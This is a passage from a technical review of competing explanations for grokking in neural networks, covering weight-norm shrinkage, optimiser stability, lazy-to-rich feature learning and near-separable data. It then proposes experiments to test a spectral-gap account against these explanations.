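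Chou and colleagues found more gradual change. They divided each network into an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that representation into scores. They studied addition modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. For each task they trained a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network, with three seeds each.

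Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. After the representations are grouped by correct answer, it is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly project the groups and still separate them with a flat boundary at least half the time. Two tight, distant clusters have a low critical dimension because they stay apart in almost any projection. The critical dimension is high for two long clusters lying side by side, which stay apart only if the projection preserves the direction between them.

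In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose. Roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall came before that point for training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent for test examples.

The test figures matter more here, because a network can group its training examples by answer just by memorising them. A figure of 50 per cent means that unseen inputs are well on the way to forming the right groups, while 5 per cent means that they have hardly begun. The result therefore supports weak and growing structure in some networks and almost none in others. Even the small figures may be slightly too high, since on the first two tasks the onset of grokking is defined as the point where test accuracy passes 5 per cent of its final level. The sparse-parity transformer grokked clearly in only one of its three runs.

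Chou and colleagues also conclude that the readout is biased towards the training set during the delay. If so, the final layer would partly mask the encoder's general structure by using it badly. They measured how closely the kernel of the last layer matches the correct answers on training examples and on test examples. In their permutation example, the difference was greatest at about the time training accuracy reached its ceiling, and fell to zero as the network finished grokking. The difference was much smaller in comparison networks that didn't grok, though these also had different output scales, learning rates or amounts of data.

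The measure only weakly supports the conclusion about the readout, because it does not use the readout's weights. The last layer's kernel consists of inner products between the representations of different examples, so it depends only on the encoder. A large difference shows that the encoder groups training examples by answer better than it groups unseen ones. This suggests that the general structure is still weak, rather than that it is strong and the readout fails to use it.

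A linear probe distinguishes between these possibilities better. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a new readout on the same training examples and tests it on unseen ones. If the new readout does well while the original network still fails, the encoder already contained useful structure that the old readout wasn't using.

Chou and colleagues applied this test to an earlier example of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network trained on only 1,000 images and started with weights six times their normal size. During the delay, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. Even so, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which is what masking by the readout would produce. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues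 regard this example as an artefact of its settings, which is a reason to be cautious about other image tasks where researchers induce grokking in similar ways.

Interventions give some evidence that the geometry of hidden representations affects grokking. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that the effective dimensionality of these representations consistently changes before the transition. Changing their geometry directly made grokking up to 52 times faster in some settings, while stronger interventions delayed or prevented it. This shows that the representation affects the length of the delay, but it doesn't show whether the general structure in it was weak or masked.

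### A circuit in the weights and a direction in the updates

A circuit is part of the network's current state, while the generalising direction in Xu's account is a direction in which the parameters have recently been moving. One can therefore be strong while the other is weak. Suppose a general circuit contributes 5 to the right answer at each of four successive checkpoints. The circuit is strong, but the window no longer includes the updates that built it. If the contributions are instead 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the circuit is weak, but the parameters are steadily moving in a direction that builds it.

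Xu's account therefore poorly fits a case where the general circuit is already at full strength but masked by memorisation. The circuit has stopped growing, and answers to unseen pairs improve because the memorised part is being removed. If weight decay drives that removal, the removal may not lower the training loss at all, and the movement would then be neither a generalising nor a memorising direction in Xu's sense.

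Weak and growing structure gives the first claim more support, because some of the recent movement must be building the circuit. Even then, the movement may not have lowered the test loss noticeably. But in the earlier example of scores, raising the right answer's score from 0 to 3 while a wrong answer stays at 6 would cut the loss on that pair from about 6.2 to 3.3. If the test loss stays flat while a circuit grows, either the circuit adds little to the scores of unseen pairs or other changes in the network cancel its effect. The second possibility resembles Xu's picture of competing directions, but it concerns the directions' effects on the loss rather than their strengths in the updates.

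The spectral account also requires the generalising direction to be about as strong as its neighbours, with no gap between them. A circuit that takes 8,000 steps to form could account for a tiny share of the movement in any one window, far below the leading directions, or it could account for most of that movement. Restricted loss would fall in both cases, even though neither fits the spectral account.

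## Other explanations of the delay

Several other explanations attribute the delay to the size of the weights, how fast the network learns different directions, the sharpness of the general solution, how much the network's features change, or the amount of data. None of these involves a gap in the network's updates, and several could be true at once. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) notes in its review of this work that grokking has no accepted unified explanation.

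### Shrinking a large solution to a small one

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the idea that memorising takes larger weights than following a general rule. Once a network has fit its training data, the gradient is close to zero and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. The delay is the time this takes:

delay ∝ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

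V is the squared length of the network's weights. V_mem is its value when the network has memorised its training data, V_post is its value after grokking, and γ is the fraction of V lost per step. If V has to fall from 4,000 to 300 and γ is 0.002, the formula gives a delay of about 1,300 steps. Halving the learning rate or the weight decay halves γ and doubles the delay.

Truong and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds of this form, so the law is exact up to a constant factor. But both bounds assume a shrinkage rate proportional to ηω. They also describe only how long the weights take to shrink, and a network with small weights need not generalise. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has the smallest weights possible but does not generalise.

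The main evidence comes from one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking step | V_mem | V_post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |

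For ω between 0.1 and 1, a straight line in 1/ω accounts for 97 per cent of the variation in grokking time. The failures at ω = 0.01 also fit the law, because it predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps and the runs lasted only 15,000. The three late successes at ω = 2 are harder to explain, because Truong and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a delay requires V_mem to exceed V_post, and here the two are equal. These runs contradict the theorem unless the networks also memorised very late.

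The law fits the learning-rate results less well. Cutting the learning rate 20-fold made grokking happen about 120 times later (100,350 steps instead of 840). If memorising took only 20 times longer, the logarithm in the formula would have to grow at least sixfold, which means a norm ratio of 14 would have to rise to more than seven million.

Changing the modulus also tests the predicted delay. When the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 across 49 runs and a slope of 1.08, close to the ideal of 1, but their averages for the seven moduli give a slope of about 2.2.

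The measured γ of about 0.0014 also implies that the weights shrank more slowly than they would under weight decay alone, presumably because the gradient counteracted some of the decay. V is a squared length, so weight decay alone shrinks it at a rate of about 2ηω, or 0.002, per step. Truong and colleagues instead compare γ with ηω = 0.001, and conclude that AdamW shrinks the weights 40 per cent faster than weight decay alone. Their printed predictions also match a rate of 0.002, not the fitted rate they say they used. With the fitted rate, the average prediction in the main experiment would be about 1,800 steps instead of 1,251, against a measured delay of 1,000.

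Truong and colleagues also tried to predict the delay from measurements made shortly after memorisation. The average error over 60 runs was 34.6 per cent, and 57 of the predictions were too long. Networks therefore tend to generalise before their weights have finished shrinking, so the opposite order of events is also possible. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), in its review of earlier work, describes a sequence in which the network first finds an efficient general circuit and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy.

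Weight decay can account for the delay in at least one simple case. *To Grok Grokking* (Mingyue Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026; not the Xu of the gap account) proves that linear regression with more parameters than examples can grok under gradient descent with weight decay. Some directions in this model's parameter space have no effect on any training example. The gradient of the training loss is zero along them, so only weight decay can remove the initial weights' components in those directions. Until it does, those components cause errors on unseen data.

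The movement that ends the delay in this model lowers the loss on unseen data but not the training loss, so it is not a generalising direction as the gap account defines it. No eigenvalue gap is involved either. In a transformer, both explanations could still hold, because weight decay could shrink the memorised solution and so change the relative strengths of the update directions. Both explanations give the same 1/(ηω) scaling, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

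### Directions that learn at different speeds

Gradient descent moves quickly along some directions and slowly along others. If the fast directions are enough to fit the training data but the slow ones are needed for unseen data, generalisation comes later than fitting. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) analyses this in a linear model with two input features. The first has variance 1 and determines the answer, while the second has a tiny variance δ and is irrelevant.

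The training points lie far from the boundary between the two classes, so even a rough solution classifies them all correctly. The test points lie close to it, where any leftover weight on the irrelevant feature gives wrong answers. Gradient descent removes that weight slowly:

weight after k steps = (1 − ηδ)ᵏ × starting weight

If the starting weight is τ times too large for the test error to begin falling, the plateau lasts about ln(τ)/(ηδ) steps. With η = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and τ = 10, that is about 23,000 steps. Dividing the gradient along each feature by that feature's variance would make both features learn at the same rate and shorten the plateau to 22 steps.

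Egalitarian Gradient Descent applies a similar idea to each layer of a neural network:

1. Compute the gradient for the layer's weight matrix, G.
2. Decompose it as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain the singular directions and S contains the singular values.
3. Set every singular value to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
4. Update the weights using UVᵀ in place of G.
5. Return to ordinary gradient descent once the validation loss shows that the network has generalised.

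If G has singular values of 5 and 0.05, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while the modified method moves equally far along both. Muon, the optimiser in one of Xu's language-model comparisons, does nearly the same thing to an average of recent gradients.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob trained two-layer networks on half the pairs for addition and multiplication modulo 79, 97 and 127. With their method, test accuracy was high after a few epochs, while ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau. They found the same contrast on sparse parity. They give no figure for the speed-up. For a related method, which amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a speed-up of more than 50-fold.

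These experiments don't show that equal speeds caused the improvement. Setting the singular values to 1 also changes the length of each step. A gradient with singular values of 0.01 and 0.0001 has a length of about 0.01, and equalising them increases it to 1.41, about 140 times as long. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob list only one learning rate per task, so the faster network may have grokked sooner because it took much longer steps. Rescaling the columns of the gradient, a simpler method that does not equalise the singular values, also sped up grokking on addition, though not on multiplication.

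The two-feature model doesn't quite describe the method either. The gradient of a linear model with one output has only one singular value, so setting it to 1 changes the length of the step but not its direction. The calculation that removes the plateau instead divides by the variances of the features.

In this explanation, the generalising direction is present from the first step, but progress along it is slow. The separation in speed between directions causes the delay instead of ending it. The two-feature model also contradicts the idea that a delay requires an unseparated direction. With full-batch gradient descent, the fast direction settles within a few dozen steps, and almost all movement is then along the slow one. The generalising direction would then be the strongest direction in the update Gram matrix, with a wide gap below it, for nearly the whole plateau.

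The gap account might still apply to real networks, because they train on small batches and the resulting noise could keep the fast directions strong. The method's success doesn't refute the account. Equalising a gradient's singular values removes the gap in that gradient's spectrum, but it need not close Xu's gap, which compares movements over many steps.

### A general solution that is too sharp to enter

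Acharya and Dhakal (2026) argue in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* that the general solution lies in a narrow valley of the loss, which AdamW cannot enter at first. They call this spectral gating. In a valley with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 30, this factor is −2, so the network jumps to the other side of the valley and lands twice as far from the bottom. It can settle only if h is below 2/η.

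AdamW divides each gradient by √v + ε, where v is a running average of recent squared gradients and ε is a small constant. The condition therefore becomes:

largest Hessian eigenvalue < (2/η)(√v + ε)

When a network has memorised its training data, its gradients are small, so v is small and only flat valleys are stable. Acharya and Dhakal propose that the gradients then fluctuate and v builds up until the limit on sharpness is high enough for the network to settle in the sharp valley.

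They tested this with a small network that learned addition modulo various numbers, using all the training data at every step. At modulus 41, the delay lasted about 200,000 steps, and the curvature at the general solution was 721 times the limit set by ε alone. This ratio is not decisive because it leaves out v. If ε had its usual value of 10⁻⁸, a typical gradient of less than 0.00001 would be enough to raise the limit 721-fold.

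The plots are more relevant, because they show the full limit rising to the measured curvature in the networks that generalised. But training often keeps curvature close to the stability limit whether or not a network groks, so the match is weak evidence that the limit delayed generalisation.

The length of the delay also depended on the modulus. Networks failed to generalise below modulus 23, generalised late between 29 and 59, and generalised almost immediately from 67 upwards. Acharya and Dhakal attribute the early success at large moduli to the difficulty of memorising so many pairs. A simpler possibility is that larger moduli provide more training data, which usually shortens the delay. Modulus 97 has more than five times as many pairs as modulus 41. Acharya and Dhakal attribute the failures at small moduli to embeddings with too few dimensions, but by their own measurements larger moduli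 need more dimensions, so small ones should be the easiest to represent.

In another test, Acharya and Dhakal added random noise of equal size in every direction to plain stochastic gradient descent. At best, this raised test accuracy to 60–80 per cent, but it never produced full generalisation. They conclude that grokking needs the direction-dependent noise of an adaptive optimiser like AdamW. That can't be true in general, because *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* reports grokking with plain gradient descent, which has no v to build up.

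Researchers disagree about whether general solutions are sharp. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes experiments in which steering networks away from relatively flat solutions delayed generalisation, and sometimes created a delay where there had been none. Relative flatness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue are different measures, so both findings could be correct, but they suggest opposite remedies for the delay.

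Spectral gating doesn't require a generalising direction in the updates during the delay. It depends on whether a Hessian eigenvalue exceeds a limit, not on how far that eigenvalue lies from its neighbours. This agrees with Xu's weight-decay condition that the generalising direction is more sharply curved than the memorising one. But Xu also derives that the flattest directions accumulate the most movement. If so, a direction leading into a very sharp valley should be among the weakest in the updates. That doesn't fit well with a generalising direction about as strong as its competitors.

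### From nearly fixed features to new ones

A network can fit its training data through small adjustments to many weights that hardly change its internal features, which is called lazy training, or it can learn new features, which is called rich training. *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* proposes that a network groks when it starts in lazy training, with features poorly suited to the task, and learns better ones only after it has fit the training data.

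Its toy model has N hidden units with weights wᵢ and an input x with D coordinates. The network's output and the correct answer are:

output = (s/N) × Σ [wᵢ·x + (q/2)(wᵢ·x)²]

answer = ½(β·x)²

The answer depends only on the hidden direction β. The number s scales the output and controls laziness. When s is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the training data, so the features barely change. The number q sets the size of the network's quadratic part, which controls how well the initial features match the task.

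At the start, the neural tangent kernel has eigenvalues of 1/D for linear patterns and 2q²/D² for quadratic ones. (The paper prints q instead of q², but its formula for the kernel gives the square.) With D = 100 and q = 0.5, the network learns linear patterns 200 times faster than quadratic ones. It therefore first fits its training examples largely with a linear function. This does not help it predict a purely quadratic answer, so the test loss rises. In the example run, the weights began to line up with β after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the test loss fell.

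The delay grows as s increases or q decreases, and disappears when s is small enough. With roughly D² examples or more, even the initial features can be enough for the network to generalise, while with too few examples it never does.

A second experiment changed the task instead of the network. The researchers replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial kernel, which let them choose how well the features matched them. The network generalised at once with the first eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalised with the 100th.

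In the paper's strongest result, these networks grok under plain gradient descent without weight decay, while the norm of their weights increases. The same happened on addition modulo 23 with 90 per cent of the pairs. Shrinking weights therefore cannot be the only cause of grokking.

The evidence for transformers is more doubtful. The paper reports that reducing the output scale, s, to 0.15 eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer on modular addition. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out that changing the scale can also change the training settings. With squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, the gradient grows roughly as s², so dividing the learning rate by s² keeps the steps comparable. AdamW already cancels most of the effect of s, so the same correction makes the steps unequal. At a scale of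 0.15, it would multiply both the learning rate and the shrinkage from weight decay by about 44.

When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger output scale generalised sooner. They also found that the network's features changed substantially throughout training, even on the training examples, and Chou and colleagues found that representations improve gradually before test accuracy rises. Both findings count against a strictly lazy first phase.

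Singh and colleagues found that a transformer generalised much sooner when they standardised the size of the signal entering its feed-forward layers. When they standardised the inputs that determine where attention goes, it did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. The training loss depended heavily on signal size during memorisation, and this dependence weakened as the network grokked. The network may have been using signal size as a shortcut for memorising examples, which is a more specific explanation than lazy training.

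Some later theory supports a milder version of the lazy-to-rich transition. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* calls the original explanation informal and derives two phases, a fast one that ends near the lazy solution and a slow one that leads to the rich solution. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), grokking can be absent because the network stayed lazy, because it learned good features early, or because too little or too noisy data led it to learn features that don't generalise.

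In the toy model, the network moves a little towards the general solution from the start, because the eigenvalue for quadratic patterns is small but not zero. The kernel has a gap during the delay, but with the useful patterns below the useless ones. To generalise, the network has to strengthen the useful patterns, so this gap must narrow before one with the useful patterns on top can open.

The feature-learning explanation fits the gap account better than the others. As features improve, the gradient along the generalising direction can grow, which is one of the two ways Xu expects a gap to open. Feature learning could therefore cause the growth that Xu's equation does not explain.

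### Data that are almost separable

Grokking can happen even in a model with no features to learn and no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies N random points in d dimensions, all with the same label. The model computes S·x + b, where S is a list of weights and b is a number called the bias, and it answers correctly if the result is negative. The right rule is to give the same answer every time, which the model approaches by making b very negative compared with the size of S.

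But the model can also lower its training loss by finding a direction S that happens to put the training points on the negative side. If some flat boundary through the origin has all the training points on one side, S and b both grow without limit, and the model never generalises perfectly. If no such boundary exists, S eventually stops growing while b continues to grow, and test accuracy approaches 100 per cent. For large random datasets, the change between these two outcomes occurs at d/N = ½.

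Just below this threshold, S does stop growing, but only after becoming very large. Beck and colleagues capture this with a model of two points, one at −σ and one at mσ, where σ is the spread of the data and m = 1 − 2d/N measures the distance from the threshold. In units of 1/σ, S settles at

ln(1/m)/(1 + m)

For 95 per cent test accuracy, b must be about 1.64 times as large as this. But b grows only with the logarithm of training time. If the spread is large enough for S to settle first, the time needed is roughly proportional to the last column:

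| Distance from the threshold, m | Final size of S | Size of b needed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1,800 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 3.8 million |

The delay can therefore be arbitrarily long, even though training accuracy is high from early on. In simulations with 40,000 points, Beck and colleagues found a substantial delay only when d/N was just below ½.

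A similar result has been reported for linear regression, where the threshold is at d/N = 1 and the delay comes from an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix that approaches zero. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a related effect in another simple model without weight decay, where leftover contributions from irrelevant parts of the input can delay or prevent good test accuracy even when the coefficient on the useful part is nearly correct.

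Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general happens near such a threshold. This would fit Power and colleagues' finding that the delay rose sharply when they removed a little training data. But nobody has identified the corresponding threshold for a transformer on modular arithmetic, and the only rule to discover in the random points here is a constant answer.

In this model, the generalising direction is present throughout, because making b more negative lowers both the training loss and the test loss at every step. No gap between eigenvalues has to open. If the spread is large, S settles early and most of the later movement is along b, so the generalising direction is already clearly separated while test accuracy is still low. The spectral-gap explanation could still be right for transformers, but a long delay after fitting the training data is not by itself evidence that the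 direction is unseparated.

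## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

A long delay fits every explanation described so far, so a useful experiment has to measure something they predict differently. The most obvious experiment, training at many learning rates and weight decay strengths, does not do this.

### Why sweeps of the training settings are not enough

Xu trained networks on addition in two setups. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay ω of 1, they grokked at about step 2,900. With a learning rate of 0.00005, a weight decay of 0.1 and a third layer, they took about 570,000 steps. The quantity 1/(ηω) is 1,000 steps in the first setup and 200,000 in the second, so grokking took about 2.9 times 1/(ηω) in both.

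This fits the gap flow equation, in which a gap grows over a time of 1/(η(h̄ + ω)), but the norm-separation law also predicts a delay roughly proportional to 1/(ηω).

The two formulas differ only in their details. In Xu's networks that learned addition and multiplication together, cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 delayed grokking by a factor of 7.4, rather than the 10 expected if the delay were inversely proportional to weight decay. The gap formula fits this result if the average curvature h̄ is about 0.04, and the norm law fits it if its logarithm is 26 per cent smaller at the lower setting. A researcher would have to measure the curvature and the weights directly in each run to tell the two apart.

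### Test 1: follow a fixed generalising direction

If the gap account is right, the generalising direction is already strong during the plateau but mixed with other directions. Testing this means choosing a direction without using the spectrum of the updates.

The line from the memorising weights to the final weights is a poor choice because most of it is shrinkage. In the networks of Truong and colleagues with a weight decay of 1, the squared length of the weights fell to a tenth. About 90 per cent or more of the line's squared length must therefore come from movement straight towards zero, whatever else changed.

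The final circuit provides a better direction:

1. Train a network on modular addition until it groks, and find the frequencies it uses.
2. Return to a checkpoint halfway through the plateau. Find the direction that lowers the restricted loss (the loss using only those frequencies) fastest on unseen pairs, after AdamW's rescaling.
3. Check that a small move along this direction, u, lowers the full loss on both training and unseen pairs. If it does not, u builds the circuit but is not yet a generalising direction.
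4. Keep u fixed and measure it in every window of updates.

The strength of u is the length of Xu, where X is the matrix of recent updates. Its overlap with each measured direction vⱼ is cⱼ = (u·vⱼ)², and the two are linked:

(strength of u)² = c₁σ₁² + c₂σ₂² + … + c_Wσ_W²

If u lies halfway between two measured directions with strengths 5.1 and 4.9, both overlaps are 0.5 and u's strength is about 5. If u's overlaps add up to 0.01, its strength is at most a tenth of σ₁.

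Xu's bracket and arithmetic networks have 131,072 attention weights, so ten random directions would capture about 0.00008 of u. A total overlap of 0.01 would be 130 times the chance level but would still leave nearly all of u outside the window. The chance level depends on how the movement is spread across the eight attention matrices. If u and the updates were both confined to one matrix, it would rise to about 0.0006. The random comparison directions should therefore have the same length in each matrix as u.

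Fixing the direction also removes most of the noise, because random fluctuations are spread over all 131,072 dimensions and very little of them falls along u. In an arithmetic network whose weakest measured strength is 0.14, independent noise would add only about 0.001 along u. The experiment can therefore detect a generalising direction far too weak to appear in the spectrum.

| Explanation | Strength of u on the plateau | Overlap with the measured directions | Change that ends the plateau |
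|---|---|---|---|
| Unseparated direction | close to that of its neighbours | large, but spread over several | the overlap gathers in one direction |
| Slow growth of features | small but rising | small but rising | u becomes strong |
| Steady movement at a slow speed | roughly constant | possibly large and already in one direction | the network has moved far enough |
| Shrinking weights | small if the circuit is already built | small | the memorised part has shrunk |
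| Solution too sharp to enter | small | small | AdamW's stability limit reaches the curvature |

If the generalising direction u stays equally strong while becoming more separated from other training signals, that would favour the gap account. Growth in u's strength would favour slow learning, but it would not refute the gap account, because Xu allows a gap to open that way. Experimenters would then need to compare runs in which u is equally strong but separated from other signals by different amounts. If separation matters, loss on unseen data should fall faster in the runs where u is more separated.

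### Test 2: vary the gap without varying weight decay

In most existing comparisons, the networks that grok have weight decay and the controls do not. A better design has four groups, with and without weight decay, and with and without grokking.

Two of the groups are easy to produce. Xu trained networks on six operations at six learning rates, with three seeds each and a weight decay of 1 throughout. Networks trained on four of the operations grokked at every learning rate, while those trained on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab never did, which gives 36 networks with weight decay that did not grok.

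Networks take longer to grok without weight decay. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* reports that some networks trained without it on 40 per cent of the addition table needed more than 500,000 steps to generalise. More training data would shorten the wait. Another option is the small network from the lazy-to-rich explanation, which groks under plain gradient descent. The computing time is manageable at this scale, since Xu estimates that all the experiments in the paper on modular arithmetic would take about nine hours on a single Apple computer.

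The experiment measures the ratio between neighbouring strengths at each position in the list. A network that never groks has no grokking step, so the researcher should pair each such network in advance with one that does grok, and measure it at its partner's grokking step. This prevents the researcher from choosing a convenient moment.

If the gap account is right, the gap beside the generalising direction should open before test accuracy rises in both groups that grok, and should stay closed in the groups that don't. If the gap opens whenever there is weight decay, it is a by-product of weight decay. If networks without weight decay grok while the gap stays closed, separation is not necessary for grokking.

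Measuring the size of the weights in the same runs would test the norm explanation. If the weights grow while a network groks, overall shrinkage can't be the cause in that network. Growing weights would be consistent with the feature-learning explanation, but that explanation also requires the features to improve in both groups that grok.

The commutator defect, which depends on how much the order of two training steps matters, shows why all four groups are needed. It rises before grokking, but it also rises in networks with weight decay that never grok. Xu found that it accelerates comparably when networks are trained on the four grokking operations without weight decay and fail to generalise.

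### Test 3: measure ratios against a realistic null model

The gap Xu reports most often is a difference between squared strengths, so it falls when the network's weights change more slowly. Repeat measurements should record every strength, the ratio of each strength to the next, and the total length of each update. They should also record the angle between the leading direction and the weights themselves, because weight decay can make the strongest movement a shrinking of the weights.

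| Explanation of the measured change | Ratios between strengths | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| A generalising direction separates | one ratio rises before test accuracy | overlaps strongly with u, if u is the leading direction |
| The network slows down | unchanged | unchanged |
| Weight decay takes over | the first ratio may rise | turns towards the line of the weights |

The null model also has to resemble training. Xu compared the path of the weights during training with random paths whose steps had the same lengths but random directions. In modular arithmetic, 68 to 83 per cent of the variation lay along one direction, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random paths. But a long random walk in many dimensions already has about 60 per cent of its variation along one direction, and this share differs little between walks, so a modest excess can be many standard deviations.

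Independent random steps also lack momentum. The null model suggested earlier is fairer because it passes random gradients through the same optimiser, with the same momentum and checkpoint spacing. Repeating this many times gives the range of values each ratio could take by chance.

A run with nine ratios in each of 30 windows gives 270 chances to find an opening. If a ratio counted as open whenever it exceeded 95 per cent of its chance values, a run of pure noise would produce about 13 false openings. The threshold should instead come from the largest excess anywhere in each simulated run. Experimenters should fix the checkpoint spacing and window length before looking at test accuracy, and repeat the analysis at two or three values of each.

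This test can show whether the reported gap is real and whether it opens in time, but not whether the gap helps the network generalise.

### Test 4: close the gap without changing the size of the step

Testing the causal claim requires changing the gap without otherwise affecting learning. The oscillation suggested earlier, along a direction that doesn't affect the outputs, would do this. Transformers have many such directions. For example, doubling an attention head's query weights and biases and halving its key weights and biases leaves its attention unchanged, because attention depends only on the products of queries and keys. Each head in Xu's addition network has 32 channels, and compensating changes like this, within and between channels, give 32 × 32 = 1,024 such directions per head.

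Suppose the generalising direction has a strength of 10 over a window of ten updates, and the next direction has a strength of 4. Two groups of networks receive an extra neutral movement of 3.16 with every update:

- In the closed-gap group, the extra movement goes back and forth along the same neutral direction. Its strength is 3.16 × √10 = 10, so the generalising direction now has an equally strong neighbour.
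- In the open-gap group, each update uses a different neutral direction. This adds 10 to every squared strength, so the top two strengths become 10.5 and 5.1, and the gap remains.

The updates are equally long in both groups, and the added movements do not change the network's answers. If the gap account is right, networks in the closed-gap group should grok later, whereas on the other explanations the two groups should grok at about the same time. The added movements slightly change the gradients of the query and key weights, so the researcher should check that these changes are similar in both groups.

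The reverse experiment would open the gap early by reducing movement along the strongest competing direction and adding neutral movement, spread over many directions, to restore the length of the step. A control would instead reduce movement along an equally strong direction that does not compete with the generalising one. If grokking came earlier only when the competing movement was reduced, that would support the gap account, although the norm explanation could also predict this result if the competing movement was maintaining the memorised solution.

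### Interventions on training so far

Xu has intervened in training on all three families of tasks, but not in a way that isolates the gap. In modular arithmetic, Xu took 16 main directions from an earlier run, two for each attention matrix. From step 500, Xu multiplied the part of the gradient outside these directions by 1 − s. At s = 0.75, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later, a delay of 20 to 25 per cent. Doing the same with 16 random directions changed the grokking time by less than 50 steps. At s = 1, no network grokked with either set of directions.

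Xu concludes that grokking needs movement in particular learned directions. But the random control is weaker than it looks. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so at s = 0.75 the control divides the whole gradient by about four. AdamW adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of this change.

Keeping the gradient at full size along the learned directions while shrinking the rest made those directions about four times as prominent as before, but grokking came later. If these directions included the generalising one, the result would count against the idea that separating it speeds up generalisation. But they summarise the whole path of the attention weights, and much of that path may be the weights shrinking.

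Xu also pushed the weights of addition networks every 50 steps along the direction in which the order of two batches matters most. Neither these pushes nor random ones of the same size had any clear effect, and all 27 runs generalised at about step 3,200. The pushes were 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. If "gradient step" means the raw gradient times the learning rate, the pushes may still have been small compared with the optimiser's own steps. With a gradient of length 0.01, the largest push would be 0.005, while an AdamW step in this network can be as long as about 0.5.

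On brackets and SCAN, Xu found larger effects:

| Intervention | Brackets, steps to grok | SCAN, steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,900 | 9,500–17,500 |
| One large push along the commutator direction | about 1,500 | did not grok in the time allowed |
| Repeated noise perpendicular to the gradient | about 40% sooner | about 8,500 |
| Gradient outside the learned directions removed | about 4,500 | about 28,500 |
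| Penalty on that part of the gradient | delayed | did not grok in the time allowed |

Some of these effects are no larger than the differences between ordinary runs. The bracket baseline of 2,900 steps matches the fastest of three seeds in the paper's learning-rate sweep. The other two seeds took 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so a result of 4,500 steps is not clearly a slowdown.

For SCAN, Xu reports that noise made grokking 32 per cent faster than the fastest baseline run, but the network that received noise grokked at step 8,500, only 11 per cent sooner than the fastest baseline at step 9,500. In the paper's sweep at the same learning rate, SCAN networks with no intervention grokked even sooner, at steps 6,500 to 7,200.

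The noise experiment could still help test the gap account. Independent noise adds about the same amount to every squared strength, which brings their ratios closer to 1. If the noise was strong enough to close the relevant gap, the faster grokking on brackets would be the opposite of what the account predicts. Xu reports accuracy and the commutator defect for these interventions, but testing the account this way would also require measuring the gap.

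### Test 5: predict the grokking step in advance

If an explanation correctly identifies the cause of the delay, researchers should be able to use it to predict when test accuracy will rise, while it is still flat. The networks they compare must share the same task, learning rate, weight decay and amount of data, because differences in these settings would otherwise be enough to predict much of the difference in timing.

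A researcher would develop each forecasting rule on one set of seeds, then apply it unchanged to new seeds halfway through their expected plateau. The rule for the gap account would use the strength of the generalising direction relative to its neighbours, and how fast that ratio is changing. The rule for the norm explanation would use the size of the weights and how fast they are shrinking. The rule for the feature-growth explanation would use the growth of useful patterns in the neural tangent kernel, and the rule for spectral gating would use the distance between AdamW's stability limit and the curvature of the general solution.

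The simplest rival forecast is the average grokking step of other seeds. In Xu's three addition runs, predicting each run from the other two gives an average error of about 13 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement. Brackets and SCAN are better tests because runs with identical settings can have very different delays. At a learning rate of 0.0005, three SCAN networks grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000.

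Xu also proposes a quantity that could serve as a forecast, called the adiabatic parameter:

A = (rate of change of the neural tangent kernel) / (ηg²)

Xu expects A to be far below 1 on plateaus and about 1 at transitions. Halving the gap g makes A four times as large, so an almost closed gap would make A high unless the kernel was changing extremely slowly. If g is the gap beside the generalising direction, A may be high throughout a grokking plateau, which would make it a poor warning signal.

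### How well the early warnings work

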